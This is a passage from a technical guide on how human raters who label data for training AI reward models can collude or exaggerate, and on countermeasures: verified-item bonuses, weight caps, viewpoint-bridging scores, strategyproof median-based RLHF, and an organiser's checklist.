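Far fewer trusted votes are enough if the organiser pays bonuses only on verified items. With trusted votes on 5% of the items and bonuses 20 times as large, the average cost stays the same and agreeing with colleagues earns nothing. Raters must not be able to tell which items are verified. Their income also becomes less predictable, since someone who judges 60 outputs would be paid a bonus on at most about three.

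Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Perceptions and Truth*, study people who rate themselves and one another on a scale from 0 to 1. In one scheme, the organiser arranges everyone in a random ring, charges each person for the difference between their self-rating and the rating from the person before them, and then shares the money among the others. Members of a clique can beat this scheme by inflating one another's ratings, or by marking down outsiders and collecting a share of their penalties.

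A second charge, based on comparing each person's rating of the next person in the ring with the previous person's rating of the same target, makes cliques less profitable. Using a different secret ring for each charge makes it hard for members to know who will check them. In a clique of 10 among 200 people, a member's randomly chosen checker is also in the clique 4.5% of the time, compared with about half the time in a clique of 100. Naghizadeh and Liu argue informally, but don't prove, that cliques gain little unless they are comparable in size to the whole population.

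If the organiser has an unbiased estimate of each person's quality, they don't need ratings from other people, so a clique has nothing to manipulate. The penalty still has to match what people gain by exaggerating. Under the scheme's squared penalty, someone who values a point of reputation as much as a point of penalty would overstate their own quality by half the scale. Doubling the penalty would halve the overstatement.

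For AI raters, the evidence-based reward that Luo and colleagues trained on avoids comparing votes, but only when a program can check the evidence.

### Limiting the influence of raters and groups

As a simple precaution, the organiser can cap each rater's total weight when combining the votes. If most raters cast about 60 votes but one casts 600, a cap of 120 reduces the weight of each of that rater's votes to 0.2. A hard-working honest rater would also lose most of their influence this way.

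Capping each rater's votes across the whole dataset won't protect individual outputs, because reversing a ranking only takes a large enough share of false votes on the outputs being ranked. The organiser should also limit how much weight one rater can give to any one author. These caps work only if the organiser checks identities, since a person with ten accounts would otherwise get ten times the allowance.

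Groups need a separate limit. Suppose six honest raters judge an output, two voting good and four bad, and three colluders all vote good.

| Method | Good votes | Share good | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 2 of 6 | 33% | bad |
| All votes | 5 of 9 | 56% | good |
| Colluders counted once | 3 of 7 | 43% | bad |

Counting the colluding group as one vote reverses the false verdict but doesn't completely remove the group's influence. On the log-odds scale that a reward model uses, the output's score is −0.69 without collusion, 0.22 with all the votes counted, and −0.29 with the group counted once.

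The organiser rarely knows whether a group votes as one. As a compromise, the organiser can count the group as its effective number of independent votes, using the formula in the first section. If the average correlation ρ between its members' errors is 0.5, the three votes count as 1.5 and the share of good votes is 3.5 out of 7.5, or 47%. The verdict stays "bad" as long as ρ is above 0.25.

Raters can exploit a rule that counts each group as a single voter. If F copies the votes of two honest rivals, the organiser may mistake all three for one group and count them only once. Keeping votes secret makes copying harder.

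### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to value an output more when very different people approve of it. The social network X does this in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections or context to posts. Other users rate each note, and X shows it widely only if people who have tended to disagree in the past find it helpful.

The system learns people's viewpoints from their ratings, so nobody has to declare one. In its basic form, it predicts a rating as

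μ + b + q + f · v,

where μ is the average rating, b is the rater's leniency, q is the note's general helpfulness, f is the rater's viewpoint and v is the note's slant. If people with one viewpoint like a note and those with the opposite viewpoint don't, the model attributes their votes to f · v. Only support that viewpoint can't explain raises q, and q decides whether the note appears.

Suppose 20 raters share one viewpoint and 5 hold the opposite one. The larger group rates output A good 90% of the time and the smaller group 10%, so A's overall good rate is 74%. Both groups rate output B good 70% of the time. A plain count ranks A higher, but giving the two groups equal weight ranks B higher, 70% to 50%.

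Giving each side equal weight can help colluders if they form one of the sides. In the example with nine raters, the colluders approve the output 100% of the time and everyone else 33%, which averages 67%, worse than the 56% from a plain count. The organiser could instead use the lowest approval rate of any side, which gives 33%. But then every side has a veto, and a colluding group can sink a rival's output by voting it down. A patient group could also vote with different sides on ordinary outputs before uniting behind its own.

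A reward model could use the same idea by predicting a good vote with probability σ(r + b + f · h), where r is the quality score and h is the output's learned slant. The developer would then score new outputs by r alone. This method requires enough votes to learn each rater's viewpoint, and raters with different viewpoints must judge similar outputs. Divisive outputs would tend to score low even when one side is right, so the method is a poor fit for questions with correct answers.

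### Training so that exaggeration doesn't pay

Raters who care how the trained system behaves can gain by exaggerating their preferences, even if nobody pays them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether a training method can remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a system they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report.

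#### One labeller who exaggerates

Each labeller values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The simplest example has two features, which we can call warmth and accuracy. Answer A has 0.5 of each. Answer B has 0.75 of warmth and no accuracy. The first labeller cares only about warmth and the second only about accuracy.

If both labellers are honest, the combined weights are 1 and 1. Answer A beats B by 1 to 0.75, and each labeller gets a value of 0.5. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike accuracy and reports a weight of −1 for it, the combined weights become 1 and 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's value rises to 0.75 and the second's falls to zero.

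The damage can be far worse, as in an example where every labeller but one values the first answer and the remaining labeller very slightly prefers the second. The second answer also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, the remaining labeller can make the second answer win, which leaves everybody else with nothing. In pairwise comparisons, labellers express intensity through consistency, so this labeller would always choose the answer with more of the irrelevant feature.

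#### The price of preventing it

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best achievable average value in the worst case, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, that is at least 90%.

The proof rests on a classic theorem about voting, which holds that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must always follow one particular voter. Suppose that voter is the first of ten. The first voter's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth almost 1 to everybody. The rule must still pick the favourite, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 10. (Rules that choose at random do no better in the worst case.)

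The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the rest. Their algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights separately from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each labeller.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

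The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. If five labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last labeller reports 10 instead of 0.6, the mean rises to 2.28 and the median stays at 0.4. The labeller at 0.2 could raise the median by reporting 10, but has no reason to move it further from the weight they want.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can still create small incentives to lie. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n), so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from each labeller. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour poorly.

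The loss in average value is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

#### Why the guarantee doesn't cover groups

The guarantee applies when one labeller changes their report and everyone else's stays fixed, but two labellers who trade favours can defeat it. Suppose three labellers have these weights and the system can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

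| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 3 | −1 |
| Labeller B | −1 | 3 |
| Labeller C | −4 | −4 |

With honest reports, both medians are −1, so the system sets both features to −1. A and B each get −2 and C gets 8. A can't gain by acting alone. But if A claims to want feature 2 and B claims to want feature 1, each with a weight of 3, both medians become positive and the system sets both features to 1. A and B then each get 2, while C gets −8. This deal works like two raters approving each other's bad outputs, and it lowers the total value from 4 to −4.

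A median still limits a colluding minority, because a group of fewer than half the labellers can't move it outside the range of the honest reports. The trade worked because A and B were two of only three labellers. A small group can also succeed among many labellers if honest opinion is nearly evenly split.

The proofs cover pairwise comparisons and rewards that are linear in known features, and the algorithm needs enough data to estimate every labeller's weights. For good-or-bad votes, a developer could divide the raters into, say, five blocks, train a reward model on each, and use the median of the five scores. This scheme would keep the median's resistance to outliers but not the strategyproof guarantee. A group confined to one or two blocks could move a score only within the range of the other blocks' scores, so the developer should put raters with suspicious links into the same block.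 The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fifth of the votes, so all five may give inaccurate scores to rare kinds of output.

### Protecting honest minorities

Many of these safeguards reduce a group's influence when its members agree unusually often, but members of honest minorities also agree with each other. Suppose 30 of 100 raters use screen readers and rate an answer bad because its layout makes it unreadable for them. The other 70 don't notice the fault and rate the answer good, so the good rate is 70%. If the organiser mistakes the 30 for a colluding group and counts their votes as one, the good rate rises to 70 out of 71, or about 99%.

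A median can hide the same fault even if no rater is accused. If the layout has a weight of −3 for those 30 raters and zero for everyone else, the average weight is −0.9 but the median is zero. Peer prediction also discourages these raters from reporting the fault, because someone who knows that most people will miss it expects to earn more by voting as if it weren't there.

The organiser can reduce this risk by counting a group's votes as one only on outputs where its members have a stake, and leaving its other votes at full weight. Colluders have a reason to inflate their allies' outputs, whereas screen-reader users reject bad layouts whoever wrote them. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers' bids with the interests their expertise would predict, and treating suspicious patterns as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of misconduct. They also warn that changes to assignment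 could penalise close-knit research communities.

If a group of raters might be honest, its votes can be checked by people who share its background but have no connection to it, as with the Catalan readers. The organiser should also record how each user group's final scores change, because a better overall average can hide a large loss for a few of them. These steps don't help if only one person on the project can recognise the fault, so recruitment matters as much as the formula for combining votes.

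### A checklist for the organiser

1. Keep writing and rating separate where possible. Otherwise, set a fixed order for who may rate whom.
2. Choose qualified raters at random, limit the chance of any pairing, and hide authors and votes.
3. Collect shared ratings on some outputs, replace gold items often, and have outsiders re-rate a random sample.
4. Pay bonuses on secretly verified outputs instead of on agreement, and let raters skip what they can't judge.
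5. Cap each rater's weight on any one author's outputs. Count a group once only where its members have a stake and other evidence suggests coordination.
6. Train the reward model with and without suspicious votes, and look for outputs whose scores change sharply.
7. Ask independent people with the same background to check a group's ratings before discarding them.
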